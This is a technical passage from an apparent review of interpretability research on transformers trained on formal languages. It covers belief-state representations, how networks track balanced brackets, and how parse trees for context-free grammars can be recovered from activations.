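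For Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information as the beliefs, so this result alone can't show which of the two the network represents. A second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction. The distances between their representations in the network closely followed the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and were only loosely related to the predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the beliefs could be recovered only by combining all the layers.

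These results are about activations. Shai and colleagues did not show how the network computes the beliefs, or intervene to test whether it uses them. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation is therefore a product of training and is not required for perfect prediction.

### How attention computes a belief

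*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the mechanism in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Each hidden state of Mess3 emits one symbol more often than the others. At every step, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. The probability of staying therefore exceeds the probability of moving to either one of the other states by (1 − 2x) − x = 1 − 3x. Each further step multiplies this difference by 1 − 3x again, so older symbols give less information about the current state.

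The exact belief depends on the symbols and their order, because each update builds on the last. A single attention layer can't make these sequential updates, since it adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out the best approximation that a sum of separate contributions could give. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds one correction for each earlier symbol, calculated as if that symbol were the only one observed.

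The trained network matched this prediction closely. For x = 0.15, the attention on a symbol was multiplied by about 0.55 (1 − 3x) with each step back, and it hardly depended on what the symbols were. The vectors that attention passes on (the embeddings multiplied by the value and output matrices) pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from that of the true beliefs, and the MLP turned it into one close to the correct shape.

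So this network also takes a shortcut instead of performing the updates in sequence. But its rate of decay still reflects how often the source changes state, and its three vectors reflect which state each symbol suggests. Piotrowski and colleagues derived both from theory and then found them in the network. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it covers only one family of very simple sources.

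### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models form belief states for an unfamiliar source. They gave six open models, the largest with nine billion weights, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state sources. They designed 30 of the sources, so these are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as good as those of a predictor given the source's rules but only the last three to five letters.

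Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For many of the sources, this was better than is possible from the next-letter probabilities alone. But probes for beliefs based on the last few letters also did surprisingly well on sequences that preserved only the letter frequencies, or only the relation between neighbouring letters. Probes did better on the real sequences in most cases, but by a smaller margin than the high R² values suggest.

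Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations at the last ten positions, replacing the part that encodes the belief with the encoding of a different belief. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the model's predictions to those the new belief implies, while inserting random beliefs did not. The test can't fully separate a belief from the next-letter prediction it contains, and Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences predictions further ahead.

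## Balanced brackets: one grammar, many different sets of weights

A finite-state machine can recognise balanced brackets up to a fixed nesting depth. The rules are short and completely known, but many different sets of transformer weights can implement them, including some that look nothing like the grammar.

### Counters and stacks

With one type of bracket, a network only needs to track the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. An opening bracket may come next if the depth is below the limit, and a closing bracket may come next if the depth is above zero. The string may end when the depth is zero.

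Counting is not enough for two types. The string `([)]` has one opening and one closing bracket of each type, but it is invalid because the `)` comes while the `[` is still open. A program would normally handle this with a stack, a list that changes only at its end. It adds every opening bracket to the list and removes the last one when its partner arrives:

| Read so far | Stack | What may come next |
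|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | `(`, `[` or `)` |
| `([` | `([` | `(`, `[` or `]` |
| `([]` | `(` | `(`, `[` or `)` |
| `([])` | empty | `(`, `[` or the end |

Because the stack records the order of the types, a finite-state machine for several types needs many more states. With a depth limit of four, one type requires five states (depths 0 to 4) and two types require 31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

The next symbol depends only on the depth and on the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. A transformer can look back over the whole string at every position, so it can search for that bracket each time instead of maintaining a stack.

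### Attention that looks like a stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported that trained networks seemed to work like a recogniser that uses a stack. Their attention maps were easy to interpret and fitted a stack-like pattern, in which each position would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

These networks had not fully learned the language, though. On long strings with two types of bracket, their accuracy was 58.82%, about the same as LSTMs'. Networks that received no special symbol at the start of the string failed completely on long strings.

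Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, worked out by hand how two layers of weights could produce such a pattern:

1. The first layer attends equally to all positions so far. An opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1, so the average at position i is the depth divided by i. The network converts this into a vector of length 1 whose angle depends on the depth.
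2. In the second layer, the attention score between two positions is a large multiple of the product of their depth vectors, plus a bonus for opening brackets and a smaller bonus for later positions.

As in the three-word network, the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the depths are equal. The second layer therefore attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. That bracket is always the last unmatched one, because every opening bracket after it is deeper. After `([]`, for example, the depth is back to 1 and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(`, so a `)` may come next.

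### A counter recovered from trained weights

A construction by hand can't tell us what training produces. Huang and colleagues recovered programs from networks that they had trained on brackets of one type. The shortest is for depths of up to four, with `a` as the opening bracket and `b` as the closing one:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
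prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means that no position gets a higher attention score than any other. The variable `a1` therefore holds the share of each symbol in the string so far. Call these shares S for the start marker, A for opening brackets and B for closing brackets. The second line is an MLP that compares them:

- An `a` may come if A − B is less than 4S.
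- A `b` may come if A is greater than B.
- The string may end if A equals B.

For the string `aab`, the program computes the following:

| Read so far | S | A | B | A − B | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `a` or the end |
| `a` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | `a` or `b` |
| `aa` | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | `a` or `b` |
| `aab` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | `a` or `b` |

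The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share, S, serves as a unit, like the variable `first` in the RASP program that counts brackets. Dividing A − B by S gives the depth, which is 0, 1, 2 and 1 in the four rows. After `aaaa`, A − B and 4S both equal 4/5, so the program rules out a fifth opening bracket.

Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. The rules are so simple that a single matrix could implement them. If we multiply the entries below by the shares and add up each row, the result is positive exactly when the grammar permits the symbol:

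| Next symbol | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 3.5 | −1 | 1 |
| `b` | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| end | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The depth limit appears in only one entry, the 3.5. The entries for A and B are opposites in every row, so inserting a matched pair `ab` never changes what may come next.

The programs for depths of up to 2 and up to 12 use more complicated variants of the same algorithm, because their attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights. Suppose an opening bracket gets twice as much attention as a closing bracket or the start marker. After `aab`, the shares are S = 1/6, A = 4/6 and B = 1/6, and (A − B)/S gives a depth of 3 instead of 1. The network can correct for this by halving every entry in the A column, since (A/2 − B)/S is 1. It would then follow the same grammar with different attention weights and different entries in the A column. Someone who looked only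 at the attention might conclude that opening brackets matter twice as much as closing ones.

Since decompilation failed for depths of up to 3, we don't know whether that network counts in the same way.

### Matched brackets have to cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what all sets of weights that solve a bracket language have in common. They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a network at a time, such as an attention pattern or a single weight matrix.

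Their main theorem is about two-layer transformers for several types of bracket with limited nesting depth. It assumes a "minimal" first layer, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. A closing bracket's depth is the depth that remains after it. The first layer of Yao and colleagues is one example of a minimal layer.

The second layer adds up contributions from all earlier positions. Each contribution is a vector v, which W_V produces from the first layer's output, multiplied by e^s, where s is the attention score. Layer normalisation then rescales the total, so only its direction matters and we can ignore the division in the softmax. (It also removes the mean of each vector's coordinates, which we can treat as part of v.)

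A matched pair in the middle of a string has no bearing on what may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets should cancel:

e^(s_open) · v_open + e^(s_close) · v_close = 0

This requires the two vectors to point in opposite directions, and it also fixes the difference between the two scores:

s_open − s_close = ln(|v_close| / |v_open|)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the position from which the network is looking back, so the left-hand side can't either. This is the balance condition. For any opening bracket and its partner, the difference between their attention scores has to be the same from every closing bracket that leaves something open. In terms of the weights,

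(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_r) = 0,

where each e is the first layer's output for a bracket, and q and r are any two such closing brackets.

Very different attention patterns can meet this condition. Take the string `([]`, after which the network has to find out that the `(` is still open. Suppose the start symbol contributes nothing, the `(` contributes the vector x, and the `[` contributes y:

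| Attention on start, `(`, `[`, `]` | Vector for `]` | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | −y | x/4 |
| 1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 1/5 | −2y | x/5 |
| almost all on `(` | any | almost x |

After layer normalisation, the first two totals are identical and the third is almost the same. The rest of the network therefore receives nearly the same input from all three attention patterns, although only the third is stack-like.

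Wen and colleagues also prove that whenever the condition holds, suitable weights exist for the rest of the network, provided the first layer's outputs are sufficiently distinct. In their construction, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, and matching brackets contribute opposite vectors along it. Matched pairs therefore cancel, leaving only the unmatched opening brackets, each in its own direction. The total records the whole stack, whatever the attention pattern. A six-layer MLP then looks up the type of the bracket at the current depth.

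### Why a perfect network must be balanced

The proof that perfect prediction requires balance resembles the pumping lemma. According to the lemma, every sufficiently long string in a regular language contains a stretch that we can repeat any number of times without leaving the language. In a string of brackets, we can repeat a matched pair.

Compare a string that starts with `(` and continues `()()()…` with one that starts with `[` and continues in the same way. After any number of pairs, the first string permits a `)` and the second a `]`. Let u be the contribution of one pair and v the total contribution of everything else. With n pairs, layer normalisation produces

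(v + nu) / |v + nu|.

If u isn't zero, this approaches u/|u| as n grows, and the influence of v disappears. Since the two strings differ only in v, the network would compute almost the same vector for both when n is large enough, and couldn't predict different brackets. So u has to be zero.

Stack-like attention doesn't avoid the problem. A softmax never gives a position exactly zero attention, so every matched pair retains some influence unless its two contributions cancel. If each pair has a ten-thousandth of the influence of the bracket that matters, ten thousand pairs together have as much influence as that bracket. A network whose attention looks perfectly stack-like on short strings may therefore fail on long ones.

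The theorem depends on normalising the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, as Wen and colleagues do. If the network adds first and normalises afterwards, similar balance conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. The signal left after the matched pairs cancel shrinks as the string gets longer, because the softmax divides it by a growing total. The vector already in the residual stream doesn't shrink, so the signal eventually becomes negligible beside it.

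### Uniform attention is enough

The simplest way to satisfy the balance condition is to set W_Q and W_K to zero, which makes all attention scores, and therefore all differences between them, zero. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer can handle a depth-limited bracket language at any length with uniform attention in both layers and no position information. When they fixed the attention this way and trained the remaining weights, the networks reached more than 99% accuracy.

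Such a network encodes the grammar in its value matrices and MLPs. Its attention map would be identical for every string of the same length, so it would contain no information about the brackets.

These networks do need a start symbol. Without one, uniform attention computes the same averages for any string and that string written twice, such as `(` and `((`. This may also help explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks needed a start symbol on long strings, although their attention wasn't uniform.

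Many other solutions lie between uniform and stack-like attention. With two types of bracket and a depth limit of four, six kinds of closing bracket leave something open (two types at depths 1, 2 and 3). Each can attend to 17 kinds of symbol (eight kinds of opening bracket, eight kinds of closing bracket and the start symbol), so there are 6 × 17 = 102 attention scores. For each of the eight matched pairs, the balance condition requires the difference between the pair's two scores to be the same for all six closing brackets, which gives 8 × 5 = 40 equations. The other 62 numbers can take any value. The scores from opening brackets are completely free, because the last unmatched bracket is then the opening bracket itself.

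### What training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether transformers always learn a stack-like pattern despite this freedom. They trained networks with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of two bracket types, nested up to four deep and shorter than 28 symbols. All the networks predicted the type of a closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but their attention was usually not stack-like and varied with the random starting weights.

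Wen and colleagues measured this variation by summing the squared differences between two networks' attention fractions on the same string. Over 40 training runs, the average for the string `[[[[]]]](((())))` was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for networks without it. Two random attention patterns differ by 2.85 on average, so Wen and colleagues conclude that different runs learn very different patterns.

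The random baseline is hard to interpret, because random patterns spread attention over many positions and two of them never differ much. Two networks that concentrate on different positions can differ by as much as 2 at every position. Further experiments with a slightly different architecture show this. The figures below are averages over 40 strings of 19 brackets with a depth limit of four, for which the random baseline is 3.33:

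| Network | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, two layers | 0.05 | 7.7 | |
| Two types, three layers | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Three types, two layers | 0.18 | 9.3 | |
| Three types, three layers | 0.23 | 8.4 | 25.7 |

The first layer hardly varies from run to run. In the three-layer networks, its attention is close to uniform, as the construction of Yao and colleagues requires for computing the depth. These layers plausibly do compute the depth, but an attention pattern can't prove it. The large differences between runs appear in the later layers, where the network has to find the last unmatched bracket.

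When Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed, minimal outputs, the average difference between runs fell from over 2 to 0.24. Their theorem applies to exactly these networks and permits a wide range of solutions, but repeated runs found similar ones. Changing the learning rate or the format of the first layer's outputs still produced visibly different patterns, most of them not stack-like. The range of solutions the theorem permits therefore explains only part of the variation between ordinary networks. Some of that variation probably arises because their first layers pass on different information.

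They repeated the experiment with networks trained on unfinished strings, such as `(([]`. The average difference between ordinary networks rose to 11.92 with position information and 14.51 without it. Some networks mostly attended to the current position and others to the start of the string. With a minimal first layer, the average difference was again small, at 0.34.

A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of brackets. In one four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, the heads in one layer attended to closing brackets and those in another layer avoided one type of bracket. Neither pattern helps with copying, because the network needs only the symbol at the current position, which is already in the residual stream.

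### Training networks to be balanced

The trained networks made few mistakes on short strings but did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. So they had not learned the grammar completely.

Wen and colleagues prove that a network which is nearly perfect on strings of N symbols must also be nearly balanced, and that the permitted influence of a matched pair shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But "nearly perfect" here means that the average error is so small that even the rarest string can't have a large one. For two types of bracket, a depth limit of four and equal chances of opening and closing, the theorem applies from 33 symbols onwards. At that length, the average squared error has to be below 16⁻³³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. No ordinary training run achieves this, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether trained networks are balanced.

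They therefore measured the balance violation, which is the influence of a matched pair relative to that of a short string of brackets. Networks with a minimal first layer had large violations after ordinary training, and those with larger violations tended to do worse on long strings.

To reduce the violation, they added a penalty to the training objective. It compares the network's outputs for a string s with its outputs for the same string after a block of nested pairs, such as `(())`:

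penalty = average of |output(s) − output(s after the block)|²

Since the block is already complete, it shouldn't affect anything that follows. Networks trained with the penalty had smaller balance violations and were more accurate on long strings. The blocks contain at most eight brackets, so the networks still saw nothing close to 400 symbols during training. They therefore probably didn't improve simply by practising on longer strings.

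The link between balance and accuracy is less clear for networks trained on unfinished strings. The violation did not predict which of these networks would do well on long strings, so it can't reliably rank networks. The penalty still reduced the violation and made the networks much more accurate, possibly because it acts on outputs and could correct several faults at once.

### Reading one weight matrix at a time

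The results so far concern attention. Wen and colleagues also have a separate theorem about weight matrices, which applies to transformers in general. They prove that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer, which can be obtained just by setting some of the random weights to zero. The large transformer needs four times as many layers, and its layers must be wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

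The proof builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks already contain small networks that work well. Removing the right weights lets two layers of the random network imitate one layer of the smaller transformer. The remaining layers, which can be anywhere in the network, can pass their input on almost unchanged.

We therefore can't tell what a network does from one weight matrix. For any matrix in the random network, there are two pruned networks that have the same numbers in that matrix but do different things. In both, the shared matrix could belong to a layer that only passes information on.

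The theorem proves that networks with misleading matrices exist, but not that training produces them. Its practical importance is also limited, because few researchers would try to understand a network from one matrix alone. But if pruning can turn random weights into any small transformer, finding a working mechanism in a pruned network doesn't prove that the original network used it. Huang and colleagues had much less freedom in pruning, because they removed whole connections instead of individual weights.

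A similar problem affects the study of individual attention heads in language models. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019 that seem to disagree. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one head at a time and found that the most important heads usually had no obvious function. Voita and colleagues removed heads while training the rest to compensate, and most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function. Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Disabling one head shows how much the other heads, left unchanged, depend on it, while retraining can change the remaining heads so much that they no longer represent the original network.

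### What the grammar does determine

Wen and colleagues prove that the grammar imposes a balance condition on a transformer's weights. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so its contributions have to cancel. The condition is an equation that holds however the network distributes its attention. We can therefore read some of the grammar from the weights, although the paper's title could suggest that we can't read any of it.

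The equation combines W_Kᵀ W_Q with the first layer's outputs, so rotating the residual stream doesn't affect it. However, checking the equation requires knowing how the network represents each bracket, so a researcher has to understand the first layer as well as the second.

The condition also changes how we should interpret differences between training runs. Two networks with very different attention patterns may both cancel matched pairs, one by attending to both brackets equally and the other by giving one bracket less attention and a longer vector. They would then have the same mechanism with different numbers, which is a less serious difference than the one between the two three-word networks. But we can say this only about perfect networks with a minimal first layer. Ordinary networks might have other mechanisms, such as the shortcuts Liu and colleagues found for finite-state machines.

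The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted are consistent with this. Their networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12 distribute attention differently, but all three compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers could see this because the method translates the attention and the later steps together. From the attention alone, an opening bracket would have seemed to matter more in some of the networks than in others.

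Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that traces a complete circuit through a particular model, and they cite the 2021 work of Elhage and colleagues as an example. Huang and colleagues cited the Wen and Yao papers for the hypothesis that transformers count brackets, and presented the programs they published in 2026 as support for it. Researchers have also found a bracket counter in a sparse model trained on computer code.

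These counters don't explain how networks handle several types of bracket, because the networks of Huang and colleagues handled only one type, for which counting is enough. The balance theorem describes how a perfect two-layer network would keep track of several types, and the first layers in the experiments seem to compute the depth. But nobody has extracted a complete program from the ordinary two-type networks in those experiments, so we don't know how they find the last unmatched bracket on short strings or exactly what goes wrong on long ones.

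## Context-free grammars: parse trees in the hidden states

In a string of brackets, the symbols mark where each subtree begins and ends. Most context-free grammars have no such markers, so the same few symbols can belong to different trees. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars whose trees are especially hard to find. They trained transformers on the strings alone, then looked for the trees in the networks' activations.

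### Grammars that hide their trees

The main grammars have seven levels of symbols. The top level contains only a root symbol, and in the five hardest grammars each of the other levels contains three symbols. The lowest level consists of 1, 2 and 3, the only symbols that appear in a finished string. Each symbol above the lowest level has two to four rules for replacing it with two or three symbols from the next level down. Generation starts with the root, and each step replaces every symbol using one of its rules, picked at random. After six steps the string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols, though most strings have between 200 and 350.

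These are some of the lowest rules in one of the grammars:

- 7 → 3 1 2 and 7 → 2 2 1
- 8 → 3 3 1 and 8 → 1 2
- 9 → 3 3

A 7 can produce `312`, but those three symbols can also appear together without forming a unit. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this happens in `331221`, which an 8 followed by a 7 can produce, and in `3312`, which a 9 followed by an 8 can produce. With so few symbols, many short stretches have several readings, although the whole string usually has just one tree. Grammars with more symbols are easier to learn, which is one reason a network with only about 100,000 weights can learn a grammar estimated from English text.

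Each of these languages is finite because the number of levels is fixed, so a finite-state machine could in principle recognise it. But Nandakumar and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of levels. The hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ valid strings. Even so, a random string of 1s, 2s and 3s has almost no chance of being valid.

### Parsing with a table

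The standard way to find the tree is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. A small example uses the five rules above, plus S → 9 8 and S → 8 7 for the start symbol, to parse the string `331221`.

A parser that commits itself too early gets stuck. It might turn `33` into a 9 and `12` into an 8, which completes an S after four symbols and leaves `21` over. Dynamic programming instead records every symbol that could have produced each stretch of the string. It starts with the shortest stretches and builds the entries for longer ones from those it already has. The string has 21 stretches, and seven of them get an entry:

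| Positions | Stretch | Could come from | In the final tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `33` | 9 | no |
| 3–4 | `12` | 8 | no |
| 1–3 | `331` | 8 | yes |
| 2–4 | `312` | 7 | no |
| 4–6 | `221` | 7 | yes |
| 1–4 | `3312` | S, from 9 and 8 | no |
| 1–6 | `331221` | S, from 8 and 7 | yes |

The last row shows that the string is valid, and tracing back from it gives the parse tree. For a string of n symbols, the amount of computation grows roughly as n³, while the number of possible trees can grow exponentially.

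Predicting the next symbol requires a second table, which lists the symbols that may follow each prefix. After `331`, there are two possibilities. If the 8 is complete, a 7 must follow, and it can start with 2 or 3. If the string began with a 9, the 1 is the first half of an 8, and only a 2 can follow. So the next symbol is 2 or 3. In general, suppose the grammar has a rule b → c a. If b may begin right after position i and c covers positions i+1 through j, then a may begin right after j.

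Both tables require the same kind of lookup. To record at position 6 that 8 and 7 form an S, a program has to combine the 8 that ended at position 3 with the 7 that ends at position 6, so information has to move from the end of one subtree to the end of the next.

### What the trained networks generate

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 86 million weights, not counting the weights for its large vocabulary. They trained each network on 4.9 billion symbols from one grammar. They also compared the original design, which uses absolute positions, with designs in which attention depends on the distance between two symbols.

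They also tested a network with fixed attention. Each of the eight heads in a layer averages evenly over a window of recent symbols, with windows ranging from 1 to 255 symbols. The attention weights are the same whatever symbols the string contains.

In their 2023 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li had the networks write whole strings or continue new ones from their first 50 symbols, and checked the results by dynamic programming. They called the accuracy near-perfect, except for the original design, which struggled with the two hardest grammars and did worse than even the network with fixed attention.

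A network could score well by repeating a small set of valid strings, so the experiments also measured variety. The hardest grammar has an entropy of 268 bits, which means that its strings are as unpredictable as 268 coin tosses. The networks' output had an entropy of between 269 and 275 bits. A second estimate uses the birthday paradox. If 20,000 random draws from a collection contain no repeats, the collection probably has something like 20,000², or 400 million, members. The networks' output passed this test for the sequences four levels below the root of the parse tree. Because 400 million is several times the number of weights, the networks can't have stored a list of these sequences.

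At each position, the researchers compared the networks' probabilities for the next symbol with the correct ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. For the hardest grammar, it averaged 0.0004 for the network with relative positions, 0.0011 for the one with fixed attention and 0.0046 for the original design.

These networks learned to continue valid strings, which is a narrower skill than parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li tested them on damaged beginnings, in which each of the first 50 symbols had a 15% chance of being randomly replaced. Networks trained on clean data wrote a continuation that fitted the original beginning only about 30% of the time. Training on some damaged strings raised this to as much as 82%, but only when the networks nearly always picked the most likely symbol. With normal sampling, they continued clean beginnings with mostly valid text but made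 further mistakes after damaged ones. They had learned that mistakes tend to occur together, which is a pattern in the damaged training data and not part of the grammar.

### Tree symbols in the activations

To look for the tree, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's activations to predict the symbol above each position in a string at every level of the tree. In `331221`, for example, the second 3 has 8 above it at the lower level and S at the top. A probe could combine activations from the whole string, but the weight it gave each position's activations depended only on the position, not on the symbols in the string.

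The results for the hardest grammar, in percent correct, were:

| Level of the tree | Relative positions | Fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the root | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |
| Second | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Third | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Just above the string | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |

The untrained network is the main control. Probes did far better on the trained networks, so training must have made the tree easier to recover. But a high score can mean little by itself. On one of the easier grammars, probes scored 100% just below the root with the trained network and 92.8% with the untrained one. Near the root, a probe can do well from position alone. In the example grammar, three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol, so a probe could predict that symbol for the beginning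 of every string.

DeBERTa is a relative of BERT that learns to fill in missing symbols from the text on both sides. It encoded the lower levels as well as the other networks did, but encoded those near the root much less well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a network can usually fill a gap from about 20 neighbouring symbols, without working out the larger structure.

Probes for where subtrees end were at least 98.8% accurate at every level on the trained network with relative positions. High accuracy is easier to reach for large subtrees, because few symbols end one. Just below the root, the probes were 99.8% accurate on the trained network and 99.4% on the untrained one. The difference was clearest at the fourth level, where accuracy was 98.8% for the trained network and 85.6% for the untrained one.

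Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probes to a single position or to that position and its two neighbours. At the last symbol of a subtree, the probes still identified the subtree's symbol accurately. The networks therefore keep the result close to where a parser could first compute it. The neighbour on the right sometimes helps because the end of a subtree may not be certain until more symbols arrive. In the small example, a parser that has just read `331` cannot yet tell whether an 8 has ended.

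The probes test only for symbols in the final tree, which are the rows marked "yes" in the table for `331221`. As Allen-Zhu and Li argue, every version of dynamic programming has to compute these entries, which they call the backbone of the algorithm. But any network that predicts well would probably encode them, whatever its method, because what can come next depends on which subtrees have just ended. Networks trained on hidden-state sources similarly encode beliefs about the state. The rows marked "no" would be better evidence for dynamic programming, because a method that found the right tree directly would not need to compute them.

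### Attention from boundary to boundary

Attention in the trained networks depended mostly on distance, with some heads attending to nearby symbols and others to symbols further back. To find what else affected attention, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the average attention at each distance and subtracted that average from the attention between each pair of positions that distance apart.

The remaining attention was strongest towards symbols that end a subtree, and it dropped quickly even one position away from them. Among these symbols, it was stronger if the attending position also ended a subtree, and strongest if the two ends were adjacent in the tree. In `331221`, position 6 would attend to position 3, which is the lookup that dynamic programming requires. Different layers and heads specialised in different levels of the tree.

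Allen-Zhu and Li see this as strong evidence that the networks largely imitate dynamic programming. They do not claim to know which version, since the steps can be ordered in exponentially many ways. The evidence is averaged over many strings, and they report no experiment in which they redirected the attention or switched off a head to see whether the predictions changed.

The network with fixed attention can't direct its attention to the ends of subtrees, because its attention ignores the symbols. Yet probes recovered the tree from it as well as from the network with relative positions, and its predictions were only a little worse, though it was also somewhat wider, with 1,024 numbers per position instead of 768. Boundary attention is therefore not necessary for encoding the tree. Ordinary networks may still use it to encode the tree, or it may only add precision to a mechanism that works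 mainly by distance. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li describe uniform attention as "surprisingly effective" but don't settle this question.

### Where the rules could be

Constructions by hand can show what the weights of a parsing transformer might look like. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, designed one that runs the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming with probabilities. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that the symbol A produces exactly the stretch from position i to position j. If every rule has two symbols on its right-hand side, longer stretches follow from shorter ones:

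α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols B and C and all split points k. In the small example, suppose that when a symbol has two rules, each has probability 1/2. Then the 8 over positions 1 to 3 and the 7 over positions 4 to 6 each have an inside probability of 1/2. The rule S → 8 7 has probability 1/2, so the inside probability of S for the whole string is 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8.

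A transformer can compute this sum as an attention score. In Zhao and colleagues' construction, the vector at position i holds the inside probabilities of all shorter stretches that start there, and the vector at position j holds those of all shorter stretches that end there. If the query-key matrix contains the probabilities Pr[A → B C], the attention score between the two positions equals α(A, i, j). Each symbol A has its own attention head, and each layer handles stretches one symbol longer than the last. The construction replaces the softmax because the head uses the score as its result.

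The grammar would be easy to read in such a network, because the query-key matrix of A's head would contain the probabilities of A's rules. Further layers compute the outside probability β(A, i, j), which measures how well an A spanning positions i to j fits the rest of the string. The product α · β is the probability that the grammar generates the string with an A over that span. For sentences of up to L words and a grammar with N symbols, the network needs 2L − 1 layers, N heads per layer and vectors of about 2NL numbers.

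This construction is far larger than real networks. A grammar estimated from English has about 1,600 symbols, so for sentences of 25 words the construction requires around 50 layers with 1,600 heads each and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. Zhao and colleagues designed an approximate version that keeps only the most frequent symbols and computes mixtures of related ones together. It needs 15 heads per layer and vectors of 1,000 numbers, and its score for matching trees drawn by linguists falls only from 78.8 to 71.3 out of 100. But because its heads compute mixtures, no head corresponds to a single symbol. If trained networks save space in the same way, their rules would be much harder to read from the attention matrices.

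Zhao and colleagues also prove that the inside-outside algorithm fills in missing words as well as any method can, if the text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar. They trained BERT-style networks on such text, and probes recovered both approximate trees and α · β, the product of the inside and outside probabilities, for different stretches. This product is closer to what the algorithm computes than the tree's symbols alone, but recovering it doesn't show whether the networks represent dead ends. For example, the 7 over positions 2 to 4 of `331221` has an inside probability of 1/2, since `312` is one of its two rules. But no complete tree contains this 7, so its outside probability and the product are both zero. A network that never represented the 7 would give the same product. Probes for the inside probability on its own would distinguish the two cases.

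Nandakumar and colleagues put the grammar's rules in the MLPs instead. Their construction predicts the next word, as GPT does, and works up the tree one level per layer. For every possible tree shape, an attention head in each layer gathers the symbols that would be siblings in a tree of that shape. The shape determines the siblings' positions, so the attention doesn't depend on the symbols, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's network with fixed attention. The MLP then looks up the siblings' parent in a table of the rules. After the last attention layer, further MLP layers work back down the tree to find the permitted next words.

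If every path from the root to a word has d steps, the network needs d ordinary transformer layers followed by 5d + 7 layers without attention. Each of these extra layers has at most 4cBM² hidden units, where c is the number of tree shapes, B is the length of the longest rule and M is the largest number of rules at any level. For a grammar with six levels of rules, the network needs 6 layers with attention and 37 without. Such a grammar can generate strings of 729 symbols, for which the construction of Zhao and colleagues would require 1,457 layers.

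The construction becomes too large when trees can have many shapes. If every symbol could have either two or three children, six levels of rules would allow about 10⁸⁸ shapes, and the vectors alone would need more than that many numbers. The theorem also requires all rules for a symbol to have the same length, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's example an 8 can become `331` or `12`. So the theorem can't explain how a network with 86 million weights learned those grammars, though Nandakumar and colleagues see similarities between the two. In their construction, the symbols of the tree have separate coordinates, so a linear probe would find them easily.

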